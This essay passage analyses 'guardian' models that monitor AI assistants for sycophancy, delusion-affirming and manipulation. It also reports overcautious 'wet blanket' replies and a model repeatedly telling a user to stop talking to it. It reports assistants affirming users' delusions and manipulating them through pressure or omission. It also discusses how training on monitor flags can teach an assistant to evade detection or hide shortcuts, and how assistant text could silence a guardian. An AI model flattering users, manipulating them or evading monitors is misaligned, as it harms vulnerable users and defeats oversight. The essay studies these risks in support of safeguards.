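None of these studies tested models from the second half of 2026. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to its predecessor on user wellbeing, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. Progress may therefore have levelled off, though that would matter little if the scores were already close to perfect. The evidence on sycophancy conflicts. Anthropic found a marked improvement in Claude Sonnet 5, but Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports on a Stanford study in which sycophancy grew over time while almost half of language models' known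 weaknesses faded.

### What training against flattery can cost

Claude Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who gradually becomes psychotic. On day 3, the user wrote that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. Claude Haiku 4.5 already treated this as a clinical problem and advised him to stop talking to it. It gave similar advice on 28 of the 30 days.

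Commenters on *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) discussed whether an assistant trained to handle delusional users like a therapist might learn to manage people instead of telling them the truth. For example, it might go along with a researcher's flawed plan rather than point out the flaw. One commenter replied that any training on human feedback already teaches a model to tailor its answers to the person. A separate guardian would let the developer keep the assistant frank and leave the monitoring to another model. But if the guardian's own notes were evasive, the problem would just move to the guardian.

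### Recognising distress without acting on it

Some assistants recognise that a user is in trouble and still fail to help. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 sixteen-turn conversations with six chatbots. It used 30 fictional users, based on 40 real cases, and gave each user two versions. Both versions became equally distressed and ended up talking about harming themselves or others, but one also had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god.

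When the researchers asked the chatbots to assess the user during the last four turns, the chatbots identified distress in at least 88% of turns with a delusion and 94% without one. Their replies to the user differed much more between the two kinds of conversation. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, directed the user towards help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3 30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

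Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were exceptions to this gap and intervened more often when the user was delusional. Claude and GPT-5.5 also confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller models. These results support better training as a remedy, but only for people who use the better models, and a cheap companion app may well run on one of the others.

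Aquilina and colleagues tried seven remedies on the four weaker models. In most of these remedies, the chatbot's model first assessed the conversation in a separate step, and the system added the assessment to the chatbot's instructions. This amounts to a guardian that uses the same model as the assistant and, like EmoGuard, gives its advice only to the assistant.

| Added before each reply | Odds of directing the user to help, compared with no remedy | Significantly fewer delusions confirmed? |
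|---|---|---|
| Assessment of distress | 1.88 times | No |
| Assessment of distress, with advice on replying | 1.71 times | No |
| Assessment of delusion | No significant rise | No |
| Assessment of delusion, with advice on replying | 1.91 times | Yes |
| Advice on replying only | No significant change | No |
| Summary of the conversation | 0.61 times | No, possibly more |
| Fixed safety instructions | 1.71 times | No |

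A guardian of this kind therefore has to identify the delusion and tell the assistant what to do about it. Even then, the models intervened less often with delusional users than with others. The comparison between remedies is also inexact, because the simulated user reacted to each reply and the conversations diverged.

Sterna and colleagues found a related gap in stronger models. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user's state as a clinical problem from day 21, but in 30 days it never advised him to take a break from the chatbot and kept offering itself as his helper. A guardian could recommend a break more easily, since it isn't the user's companion. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave that advice on 23 days while remaining supportive, so an assistant can also do this. The study ran each model only once, on one script, so these results are examples rather than reliable rates.

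### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, as Morrin (2026) notes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. In *DelusionEval*, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases when given the usual excerpts and in 41.1% when also given another 350 earlier messages. Longer histories also led to more delusional and relational replies, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had behaved that way.

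Retraining can reduce this weakness. Morrin describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. In Nicholls and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, but the safer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, became more protective as the evidence of delusion accumulated. Lee's delusion was unmistakable by the end, which may have made their task easier than in a real log full of ordinary talk.

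One advantage of a guardian is that it hasn't spent weeks agreeing with the user. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) used simulated users to test mainly Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer small models. The model correctly criticised delusional claims when they were presented on their own, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. When it was told to be honest or asked to assess its own conduct, it pushed back for a few turns, then went back to affirming them. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that the model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. If so, a guardian that corrects the assistant would have to repeat its advice throughout the conversation, or remove some of the earlier replies from what the assistant reads.

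Even if a guardian reads a long transcript afresh, the length may affect it in the same way as it affects the assistant. Models also differ greatly in how well they resist repetition. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a test in which a user kept insisting on a false statement. The share of replies that affirmed the statement ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% across the seven models. A developer could run the same kind of test before choosing a model for a guardian.

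The assistant's long history with the user can also be useful. When Lee wanted a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as true and offered to help him write that his thoughts had become overwhelming and he couldn't cope alone. The safer models took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee would be less likely to see their change in behaviour as a betrayal. A guardian can't do this because it didn't write the earlier replies. If it abruptly ends the conversation instead, it may do harm. Morrin cites research in which imposed endings to psychotherapy were associated with worse outcomes.

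### Would the guardian make the same mistakes?

A guardian is useful only if it succeeds where the assistant fails. Suppose the assistant responds badly to 5 of every 100 messages from delusional users, and the guardian fails to recognise the problem in 20 of the 100. If their errors are independent, the guardian will miss one of the assistant's five failures. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both fail on the same message is:

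a × b + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

Here a is the assistant's error rate (0.05) and b is the guardian's (0.20).

| Correlation between errors | Assistant's failures that the guardian misses, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 |

The guardian's sensitivity is 80% in every row, but at a correlation of 0.4 it catches almost none of the failures it was meant to catch. Developers therefore need to test a guardian on the failures of the assistant it will monitor. None of the guardian prototypes came with an estimate of this correlation. SHIELD caught a smaller share of GPT-4.1's bad replies than of a very small model's. This may mean that a better assistant's remaining mistakes are harder to detect, but the numbers are small.

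Aquilina and colleagues' results suggest that the same model can sometimes work as both assistant and guardian. Qwen3 30B confirmed delusions in more than half of its turns, yet it was the best of the weaker models at identifying them, with an F1 score of 0.87. OLMo did poorly in both roles and missed 80% of the delusional turns. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns from users who were distressed but not delusional. How a model behaves as an assistant is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work as a guardian.

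Models may also be too lenient when they judge their own replies. After the full conversation with Lee, Nicholls and colleagues asked each model to evaluate its conduct in light of real cases of harm. GPT-4o claimed that it had consistently promoted "mental well-being and stability". Another OpenAI model had written the earlier replies, but the test presented them to GPT-4o as its own. A guardian should probably receive the conversation as a transcript between two other parties, though one example can't show how much that would help.

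A judge isn't always lenient towards a related model. Aquilina and colleagues' main judge was a close relative of the Qwen3 chatbot but still rated it among the worst, and a different judge led to the same overall conclusions. *DelusionEval* used one OpenAI model to judge other OpenAI models, so GPT-5.4's good scores would be more convincing if a second judge from another company gave similar ones.

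The transcript could mislead a guardian. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, adding a summary of the conversation made chatbots less likely to direct users to help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion as background fact. In *DelusionEval*, a large Qwen model often justified its replies in its written reasoning by treating sincere conversations as fiction or roleplay. A guardian reading the same conversations could make the same error.

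Luthra's results suggest a possible remedy. One model could extract the claims the assistant endorsed, and a fresh copy could judge each claim without seeing the conversation. A claim that a government is sending someone messages through advertisements would look implausible on its own, however gradually the conversation had led up to it. But this would also remove the evidence that a conversation is fiction, so the novelist with a paranoid narrator would trigger even more false alarms.

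Another option is a different kind of detector. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave chatbots a running DelusionScore from their simple text classifier, simulated users' delusional language rose substantially less. A classifier trained on Reddit posts is unlikely to fail in quite the same way as a chatbot, but it has its own blind spots, such as delusions that look like physics. Some tasks may not need a second model, since a sceptical system prompt worked about as well as some wardens in Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations.

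### Training the assistant on the guardian's flags

A provider could combine the two approaches by penalising the assistant during training whenever the guardian flags a reply. Training would then reward the assistant equally for manipulating less and for manipulating in ways the guardian doesn't detect.

Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before an answer. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

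The analogy with manipulation is only partial. Written reasoning is evidence of what a model does, and a model can take a shortcut without writing about it, but a manipulative reply acts on the user through its words. If training removes the invented deadline from the reply to the man with the café, he no longer feels that pressure, whatever else the model has learned. A penalty on visible replies can therefore do good that a penalty on reasoning may not.

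It works less well against manipulation by omission. The assistant could drop the deadline and the praise, describe the lease calmly and accurately, and leave out the two earlier closures. A guardian that looked for pressure and flattery would find nothing wrong, and the man might still sign. The analogy is closest when the guardian also reads the assistant's reasoning, because penalising a plan to mislead the user could teach the assistant to carry out such plans without writing them down.

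Training could help users and weaken the guardian at the same time. In an invented example, 100 of every 10,000 replies are manipulative and the guardian catches 90. Training then removes nine tenths of the kind it catches and doubles the kind it misses, leaving 9 that it catches and 20 that it misses. Manipulation has fallen by 71%, but flags have fallen by 90%, so the improvement looks bigger than it is. The guardian's sensitivity has also dropped from 90% to 31%. Morrin makes a similar point about fixed sets of test prompts, which become less informative once developers have trained models on them.

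A provider that trains on flags would therefore need a second guardian, preferably built on a different model, whose flags are never used in training. If the first guardian's flags fell much faster than the second's, the assistant would probably be learning to avoid detection. Both guardians could miss the same omissions, so the provider should also test whether people make better decisions with the retrained assistant, as the hotel and fund experiments did. Alternatively, the provider could use flags only to find bad conversations and train the assistant on better replies written by people, so it is never rewarded for evading the guardian.

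## When is it right to protect someone's reasoning unasked?

Even an accurate guardian needs a justification for stepping in unasked. A warning that an assistant has a hidden sales goal is easy to justify, because it gives the user a relevant fact and leaves the decision to them. Secretly changing the model or alerting a relative is much harder to justify unless the user agreed beforehand. A note about the user's own thinking falls in between, and is the most likely to treat an unusual belief as an illness.

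### What counts as paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is that person's welfare, interests or values. Dworkin's older definition, in *Paternalism* (1971), refers to people who are coerced. The encyclopedia's definition also covers lies and withheld information, which matters here because a guardian rarely forces anyone to do anything.

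John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may compel adults only to prevent harm to others, though it may advise, argue with and plead with them for their own good. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill allows a passer-by to pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill allows just a warning, unless the man is a child, delirious, or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that stops him from reflecting. This exception may well cover someone three weeks into a delusional spiral, but it may also cover a novelist absorbed in work close to a deadline.

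The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he found it preposterous, when put bluntly, that a state should be the permanent guardian of its citizens' interests. He later distinguished hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from fully voluntary choices, from soft paternalism, which protects them only from choices that aren't voluntary enough. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice can fall short because of coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning or haste. The more serious and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be, so giving away one's savings calls for more thought than buying a bad book.

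Another distinction is between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. A man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float is wrong about a fact, but if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the mistake, if there is one, is in his values. A guardian that corrected only mistakes about means would stop the first jump and not the second.

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry to improve what they believe or know. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps misleading evidence from a jury so the jurors are more likely to reach the truth. In Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 account, the paternalist limits people's freedom to gather and weigh information as they see fit, and does so without consulting them.

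In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. If truer beliefs matter because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering. If a guardian talked a man out of a harmless theory about Atlantis that he enjoys, he would have one fewer false belief, but that seems a poor reason to interrupt him.

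### Four interventions

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed three criteria for justified paternalism, which Sunstein and Thaler (2003) cite with some approval in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. The table applies these criteria to four things a guardian might do.

| Intervention | Is the user's judgement impaired? | Is the intervention temporary and reversible? | Would it prevent serious, irreversible harm? |
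|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the assistant has a hidden sales goal | Not necessarily, but the user lacks a fact | Yes, the user can ignore it | Sometimes, if the user's savings are at stake |
| Note that the conversation has become repetitive and grandiose | Perhaps | Mostly, though it may hurt | Usually unknown at that point |
| Unannounced change of model | Perhaps | Only if the user notices | Sometimes |
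| Alert to a relative | Perhaps, or clearly in a crisis | No | Yes, if it prevents a suicide |

The warning does badly on the criterion of impaired judgement, but it needs the least justification because it is hardly paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that warning labels on cigarette packets don't interfere with a smoker's liberty.

### Manipulation has already bypassed consent

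The best argument for warning people about manipulation is that someone else interfered with them first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists undisclosed goals among the ways an assistant could influence people while bypassing their deliberation. A client who doesn't know that a broker earns more from one fund hasn't agreed to let the broker's assistant steer him towards it. By Feinberg's standard, his choice of that fund is less than fully voluntary because he is mistaken about a relevant fact, and telling him that fact makes his choice more voluntary.

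Mill defended labels on poisons on similar grounds, arguing that a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a product is dangerous. He was more suspicious of advice from people who profit from it. He thought adults should be free to gamble, but saw considerable force in the case for shielding them from people who make a living by encouraging it.

This argument justifies disclosing the goal but not telling the client which fund to buy. It also applies only if the goal exists. If the broker is honest, the guardian has given the client a false belief without his consent and made his decision less informed. A guardian should therefore separate facts from inferences, because the client can check whether the assistant's operator sells one of the funds but can't easily check whether the assistant is manipulating him.

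### Is there a neutral default?

When a man tells an assistant that his neighbours are filming him, the provider can't avoid influencing him, because agreement, doubt and a change of subject will all affect what he thinks next. Sunstein and Thaler make this argument about a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put something first, and the customers may have no settled preference for her to follow. She could arrange the food at random or to make people as obese as possible, but it seems better to arrange it for their benefit and leave them free to choose something else. Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism, and such arrangements became known as nudges.

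The argument for protecting someone's reasoning unasked is stronger when their judgement is impaired. If the man has barely slept for a week and believes he has a mission, he is poorly placed to choose between an assistant that questions the mission and one that celebrates it. Leaving the flattering assistant in place is also the provider's decision, and its effect is predictable.

A cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order, but it doesn't have to watch each customer eat and assess their state of mind. Similarly, a provider has to choose how its assistant behaves, so the argument supports a better assistant for everyone more directly than it supports a guardian that assesses each user.

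The case for unasked protection is also weaker when the user already has a preference. OpenAI's router moved people away from a model they had chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject it once they learned of it, and it would then stop working. Many of the subscribers who complained would probably have switched back at once, so by this test the change limited their autonomy.

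A provider that intervenes secretly can't easily defend itself by comparison with Goldman's judge, because jurors know that judges exclude evidence and lawyers can challenge the ruling. Withholding information can also make a user's other beliefs less accurate. If a provider silently replaces a flattering reply with a sober one, the user gets a better answer but loses evidence that his usual assistant flatters him. He might need that evidence a week later to judge the assistant's advice about his pension.

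Secrecy may not be necessary. The encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice had no less effect when people were told it had been chosen because defaults usually work. This is only suggestive, since patients filling in a form differ from someone in distress during a chat. Still, in an emergency a provider could change the model immediately and say so in the same reply, since the danger justifies acting quickly but not hiding the change.

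### When an unusual belief looks like an illness

A note that a conversation has become repetitive and grandiose is a judgement about the user, even if it mentions only the text. Mill would permit it as a form of remonstrating with the user. But many healthy people have repetitive and grandiose conversations. Prayer is repetitive, and founders of companies and religions tend to think they are very important. Feinberg points out that rational people, including great philosophers, can hold beliefs that other rational people consider unreasonable. One unreasonable belief is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost the ability to reason.

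Mill complained that in the lunacy trials of his day, people pried into the details of a person's daily life and presented anything unusual to the jury as evidence of insanity. A guardian trained on typical conversations could also mistake unusual thinking for impaired thinking, but it would judge far more people and do so without a jury.

Good overall accuracy could hide the problem. Suppose 100,000 harmless users include 2,000 members of a small religious group who often write about messages from God. A guardian wrongly flags 20% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 400 false alarms in the group and 98 outside it. The guardian's specificity is 99.5%, but 80% of its false alarms fall on the 2% of users who belong to the group. Its developers would discover this only if they tested it separately on such groups.

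Dissent is also hard for a guardian to judge, because the same advice can harm one user and help another. An assistant that says powerful people will try to suppress a discovery is often feeding a delusion, but the same statement may be sensible advice for a nurse who has found that her hospital is hiding deaths. SHIELD's prompt lists encouragement to withdraw from other people as one of five dangers, yet a woman planning to leave a controlling religious community needs help to withdraw. Flagging that help would favor the community, but a guardian that never flagged such help would miss an assistant talking a lonely man out of his last friendship. Either rule would reflect a view held by the guardian's makers about which ties are worth keeping.

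Public surveys may not settle which interventions are acceptable. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, people on the left supported nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges illustrated with conservative ones. People on the right did the reverse. People surveyed about guardians might likewise approve of notes only when they question someone else's beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) leaves open how much "friction" is best for a person's thinking and when upholding standards of reasoning is justified.

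A guardian can reduce the risk by describing what the assistant did. For example, it could point out that the assistant has agreed with the user's last 30 claims without asking for evidence for any of them. That is useful to a theologian, a whistleblower or someone who is becoming ill, and the guardian doesn't have to decide which of them it is addressing. One such note barely limits how someone thinks through a question if they can dismiss it, but a note after every prayer would interfere with their thinking.

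### Telling a relative

Arneson calls absolute opposition to paternalism fanaticism, because a slight interference can protect an enormous good. If a woman writes that she has the pills and will take them tonight, even a soft paternalist can support a call to her sister, because someone needs to find out whether she is acting voluntarily before it is too late, as in Mill's bridge example.

An unrequested alert to someone's family is very hard to defend when delusion is suspected but there are no signs of danger. A man who has come to believe that he is a prophet may be in no danger at all, and if his family is told, they may mock him for years or try to take control of his money. A relative may also be the source of the danger. If a woman confides in an assistant about her violent husband, the system must never contact him.

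### Agreeing in advance

Trusted Contact, OpenAI's alert system for suicide risk, avoids much of this difficulty because users choose their own contact. This advance consent matters morally as well as practically. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* describes paternalistic practices as ones that do not seek the person's prior approval, so an intervention someone has requested is not paternalistic in that sense.

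Protecting someone's reasoning is harder to justify when the person later objects. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise gives instructions to be followed even if they later object. For example, a woman who has had two manic episodes might instruct her guardian to contact her brother if she stops sleeping and starts writing about a special mission, even if she insists at the time that she is fine.

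Feinberg's theory supports such contracts because, according to Arneson, it allows a person's past voluntary choice to bind him in the present. It does not allow a provider to override someone now on the grounds that he will be thankful later. The contract also makes flags more reliable, because people who sign one are more likely to need it. If 5% of signers were relapsing in a given week, 38% of the flags from a guardian with SHIELD's error rates would be correct, compared with under 1% when it monitors everyone for psychosis.

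Odysseus was better off than the woman because he was bound only for an afternoon and his crew knew when the danger began and ended. A guardian has to infer the start and end from text. The woman might have changed medication and started a charity, which would give her a real mission and a good reason for late nights, but she can't prove that she is well if the guardian treats every objection as a symptom.

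Mill's treatment of contracts suggests limits on a guardian's contract with its user. He held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justifies letting him make it. He doubted that any contract, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A guardian's contract could expire every six months unless renewed. It could let the user cancel after a three-day delay, and name a doctor or friend who could end it immediately. Above all, the user must write or at least choose the terms, so a clause deep in the conditions of service would not qualify as a Ulysses contract.

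### The gambler's two wishes

*Guardian Angels* proposes building a guardian around one user's own values to avoid paternalism. One reader asked what the guardian should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop. The principle that a guardian must never steer its user away from her own values does not settle which it should do, because she wants both.

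A guardian that learns to imitate a gambler from her records may wrongly favour her betting over her wish to quit. It may find 300 bets and four messages about wanting to quit. The bets better predict what she will do tomorrow, but they are poor evidence of what she would want her guardian to encourage. Another reader imagined a guardian that cuts off the internet at eight in the evening because it predicts that the user would have done so anyway, but even a correct prediction would not give it permission.

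The proposal's main safeguard is that the model asks the user when it is unsure. This works well if she answers consistently, but she may say "find me better odds" during a match on Saturday night and "don't let me do that again" on Sunday morning. Whoever decides when the model asks therefore largely decides which of these wishes it follows.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) regards paternalism as justified, in rare cases, when a person's conduct has departed from her own goals and values and the helper knows this. The helper then tries to make the choice she would make if she understood her situation and applied her values to it. This favours stopping, provided the guardian is confident about what she values. The risk is that a guardian will take a wish to be her real one because it is respectable. The reader's other example was someone obsessed with climbing the corporate ladder. A guardian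 that treated such ambition as a compulsion and discouraged it could easily be imposing its makers' idea of a good life.

Whether a guardian should step in unasked when a user gambles depends on what kind of gambler she is. If she believes she is winning overall, the guardian can show her the total she has lost, which corrects a factual mistake and leaves the choice to her. If she knows the total and accepts it as the price of a hobby she enjoys, the guardian should leave her alone. If she has repeatedly tried to stop and failed, it should invite her, at a calm moment, to set a limit that takes a day to lift. Until she answers, it could decline to look for better odds but still let her place the bet.

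This approach works less well when neither wish is a lapse. Someone losing her faith might ask in March for help staying in her religion and in June for help leaving it. A guardian that still enforced the March request would override what she wants now, and she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The guardian should probably follow her current wish and, at most, remind her of what she wrote before.

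### Leaving the thinking to the guardian

People may also start to rely on the guardian instead of their own judgement, which would defeat its purpose. Feinberg warned that adults treated as children will in time become like children, and will soon lose the power of rational judgement. No study has followed a guardian's users for long enough to test this prediction, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives a reason to take it seriously. People tend to trust automated systems too readily, and may come to see an assistant as a neutral part of the background when it isn't. A guardian may seem even more neutral because its stated purpose is to protect them.

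Monitors can mistakenly lead people away from sound advice, as Wachowiak and colleagues' warden did when the assistant was honest. The drop in good decisions was larger among simulated users, who were unusually obedient, than among people. Obedience may not explain the whole gap, because the simulations also covered more scenarios, but it would make a guardian's mistakes more harmful.

Suppose a guardian sends 100 notes, each warning that a recommendation is bad, and 30 are correct. Someone who obeys every note avoids 30 bad recommendations and rejects 70 good ones. Someone who checks each note and judges it correctly 80% of the time avoids 24 bad recommendations and rejects only 14 good ones. Compared with obeying every note, checking keeps 56 more good recommendations but lets through 6 bad ones.

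A guardian's silence can also mislead people. Suppose a user notices half of all manipulative replies on her own, and the guardian flags 80%. If she stays alert and their errors are independent, only 10% of manipulative replies will get past both of them. If she stops checking because the guardian hasn't flagged anything, 20% will. That is still better than the 50% she would miss alone, but she may also use assistants that the guardian doesn't cover. If she has completely lost the habit of checking, she will miss all the manipulation from those assistants, and she will be worse off than she was without a guardian if they produce more than 37.5% of the manipulative replies she receives.

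A guardian can make deference less likely by giving users something to check. Each of AI Watchdog's notes contained a question instead of a recommendation, so people still had to compare the hotels themselves. A guardian could also regularly tell users which assistants it doesn't monitor, and occasionally let them judge a past reply before seeing its verdict. These exercises would take time and many users would skip them, so developers would need to test whether people who have used a guardian for several months can still spot manipulation with it switched off.

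## Who should run the guardian, and who may see what it sees?

No single operator suits every job a guardian might do. The provider can best correct its assistant's mistakes and respond to a crisis, but it is a poor judge of whether its own assistant manipulates people for profit. A guardian on the user's device keeps conversations private, but the small models that fit there make more mistakes and can't call for help. A public body would probably do more good inspecting guardians than reading private chats. Any of these operators could hold records about people's mental health, so the choice also depends on what the guardian stores.

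### What a guardian has to read and keep

A guardian needs a record covering weeks or months, often across separate chats, to recognise a delusional spiral or a growing dependency. It doesn't need full transcripts and could keep short notes, as OpenAI does for a few acute dangers. But notes can do more damage than transcripts if they leak. A thief with a year of transcripts would have to search through recipes and work emails for anything embarrassing, but could immediately read a note that a man believes an intelligence agency is following him. A safer record would describe the assistant's behaviour, such as how many of the user's claims it accepted without asking for evidence.

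A flag for possible psychosis is a statement about someone's health, even though no clinician made it and it is usually wrong. At SHIELD's error rates, a guardian that checked a million users once would wrongly flag about 51,000 of them. An employer, an insurer or the other side in a custody dispute might still take such a flag seriously.

Deleting flags quickly limits the damage. Suppose a guardian has a specificity of 99.9%, checks each user once a week and makes independent errors. If it keeps flags for a year, about 5% of users without a problem will have at least one on file (1 − 0.999⁵²). If it deletes them after four weeks, only 0.4% will at any given time. For a service with 900 million users, that is roughly 46 million people compared with 3.6 million. But a guardian that deletes all its data after four weeks can't detect a dependency that develops over six months, so the retention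 period should depend on the problem.

### Four possible operators

| | Provider | Independent company or charity | Public body | User's own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every conversation with its own assistant | Whatever the user shares, perhaps from several assistants | Only what the law or the user gives it | Whatever the device can read |
| Incentives | Keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits | Keeping subscribers or donors | Political pressure, fear of blame | Closest to the user's own |
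| Competence | Most data, strongest models | Fewer real cases to learn from | Depends on staff and budget | Limited by the device |
| Means to act | Can change replies or call for help | Usually advice only | Could set rules and penalties | Usually advice only |
| Accountability | Courts, regulators, customers | Contract and consumer law | Courts and parliament | Almost none if it fails silently |
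| If someone captures or hacks it | Millions of histories exposed, or warnings suppressed | Chats with several assistants exposed | A government could watch dissent | One person exposed |

A provider that runs the guardian has a conflict of interest, because the guardian may have to tell one of the provider's heaviest users to stop. Khaleej Times reports that when OpenAI's safety researchers wanted to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions, they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues also thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough. That objection may have been sound, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider is being scientifically cautious or protecting its business.

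However, the provider doesn't always gain from longer conversations. A subscriber on a flat fee costs more to serve the longer they talk, so the provider mainly wants them to renew. Advertising strengthens the conflict of interest because every extra message can earn money. The risk of lawsuits weakens it, since a death linked to an assistant can cost the provider far more than a lost subscription.

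Liability can also discourage a company from checking conversations for problems. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine's messages 377 times, as his parents allege, those flags are evidence against the company. A competitor that never checked would have no such record. A legal duty to detect a problem removes the advantage of not checking. It also influences what companies look for. Before the reports of delusional conversations, according to Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not for distress.

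An independent operator has less reason than the assistant's provider to protect the assistant. It could also notice when someone asks three different assistants to make the same decisions, which no single provider can see. But a company that sells warnings has a reason to find things to warn about, and it may later sell itself to a provider or depend on one for access. A charity can avoid the incentive to over-warn more easily than it can avoid ties to a provider. With either kind of operator, users would have to share their conversations with a second organisation besides the provider, and that organisation could leak them.

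A public body has no product to sell, but it could do the most harm if its purpose changed. A government that could read conversations for signs of irrational belief could start to count opposition to the government as one of those signs. A regulator can be useful without reading any chats. For example, under Bill C-34, now before the Parliament of Canada, chatbot companies would send a safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission. The plan would describe their risks, the measures they take to address them and how well those measures work, and would contain no personal information.

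Even this limited role depends on the regulator's independence. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler presents the argument of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, that the proposed Commission would be less structurally independent than the country's Privacy Commissioner and less financially independent than its broadcasting regulator. OpenMedia wants members of parliament from all parties to vet nominees, and a full quorum of commissioners to be required before the Commission can act.

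Any of these operators can also lose control of the guardian. The guardian reads text from an untrusted assistant, which could include instructions to stay silent. The operator should therefore test whether a conversation can switch the guardian off, and record every change to the guardian's instructions.

### What can run on a phone or laptop?

Whether a guardian fits on a user's own device depends mainly on memory:

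memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress a model's parameters to 4 bits each, which may make it somewhat less accurate. The table lists how much memory models from the studies covered earlier would need at 4 bits per parameter. None of those studies reported testing the compressed models on phones or laptops.

| Model | Memory | Suitable device | Result in a related task |
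|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 GB | Recent phone or most laptops | One of the two best trade-offs as a warden for simulated users |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.5 GB | Laptop | Missed 80% of delusional turns |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 GB | Laptop | Flagged 62% of turns from distressed users without delusions |
| Qwen3 30B | 15 GB | Laptop with 32 GB | F1 of 0.87 for identifying delusions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | Workstation or laptop with 64 GB | Agreed with AI Watchdog's script on about 80% of turns in use |

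The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ. They suggest that an ordinary laptop can run a guardian that gives useful advice about a sales conversation, but that models of about 8 billion parameters were unreliable at recognising delusion. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones of the same size probably do better. In the closest direct comparison, Contro and colleagues' test on manipulative chatbots, the small trained model did about as well as flagging every conversation would have, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

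Long conversation histories are a harder problem than the size of the model. A language model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of 1,024 two-byte numbers in each of its 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes in total. A conversation of 100,000 words would need about 17 gigabytes, four times as much as the compressed model itself. Allan Brooks's million words would need 170 gigabytes and are about ten times longer than the model can process at once. A local guardian would therefore have to work from notes or counts, and a mistake in an early note could affect every later judgement.

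A small local model could do the first check and send only suspicious conversations to a stronger model run by a remote company. If it sent 5% of conversations, the company would never see the other 95%. But the 5% would include many of the most private ones, so the guardian should ask the user before sending anything.

A guardian also needs access to the conversation. A browser extension can read a chatbot's web page, but phones usually prevent one app from reading another, so providers would have to give the user's guardian access. The person who controls the device may not be its main user. For example, a controlling husband could install a guardian on his wife's phone and read its notes about her.

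### The Tumbler Ridge case

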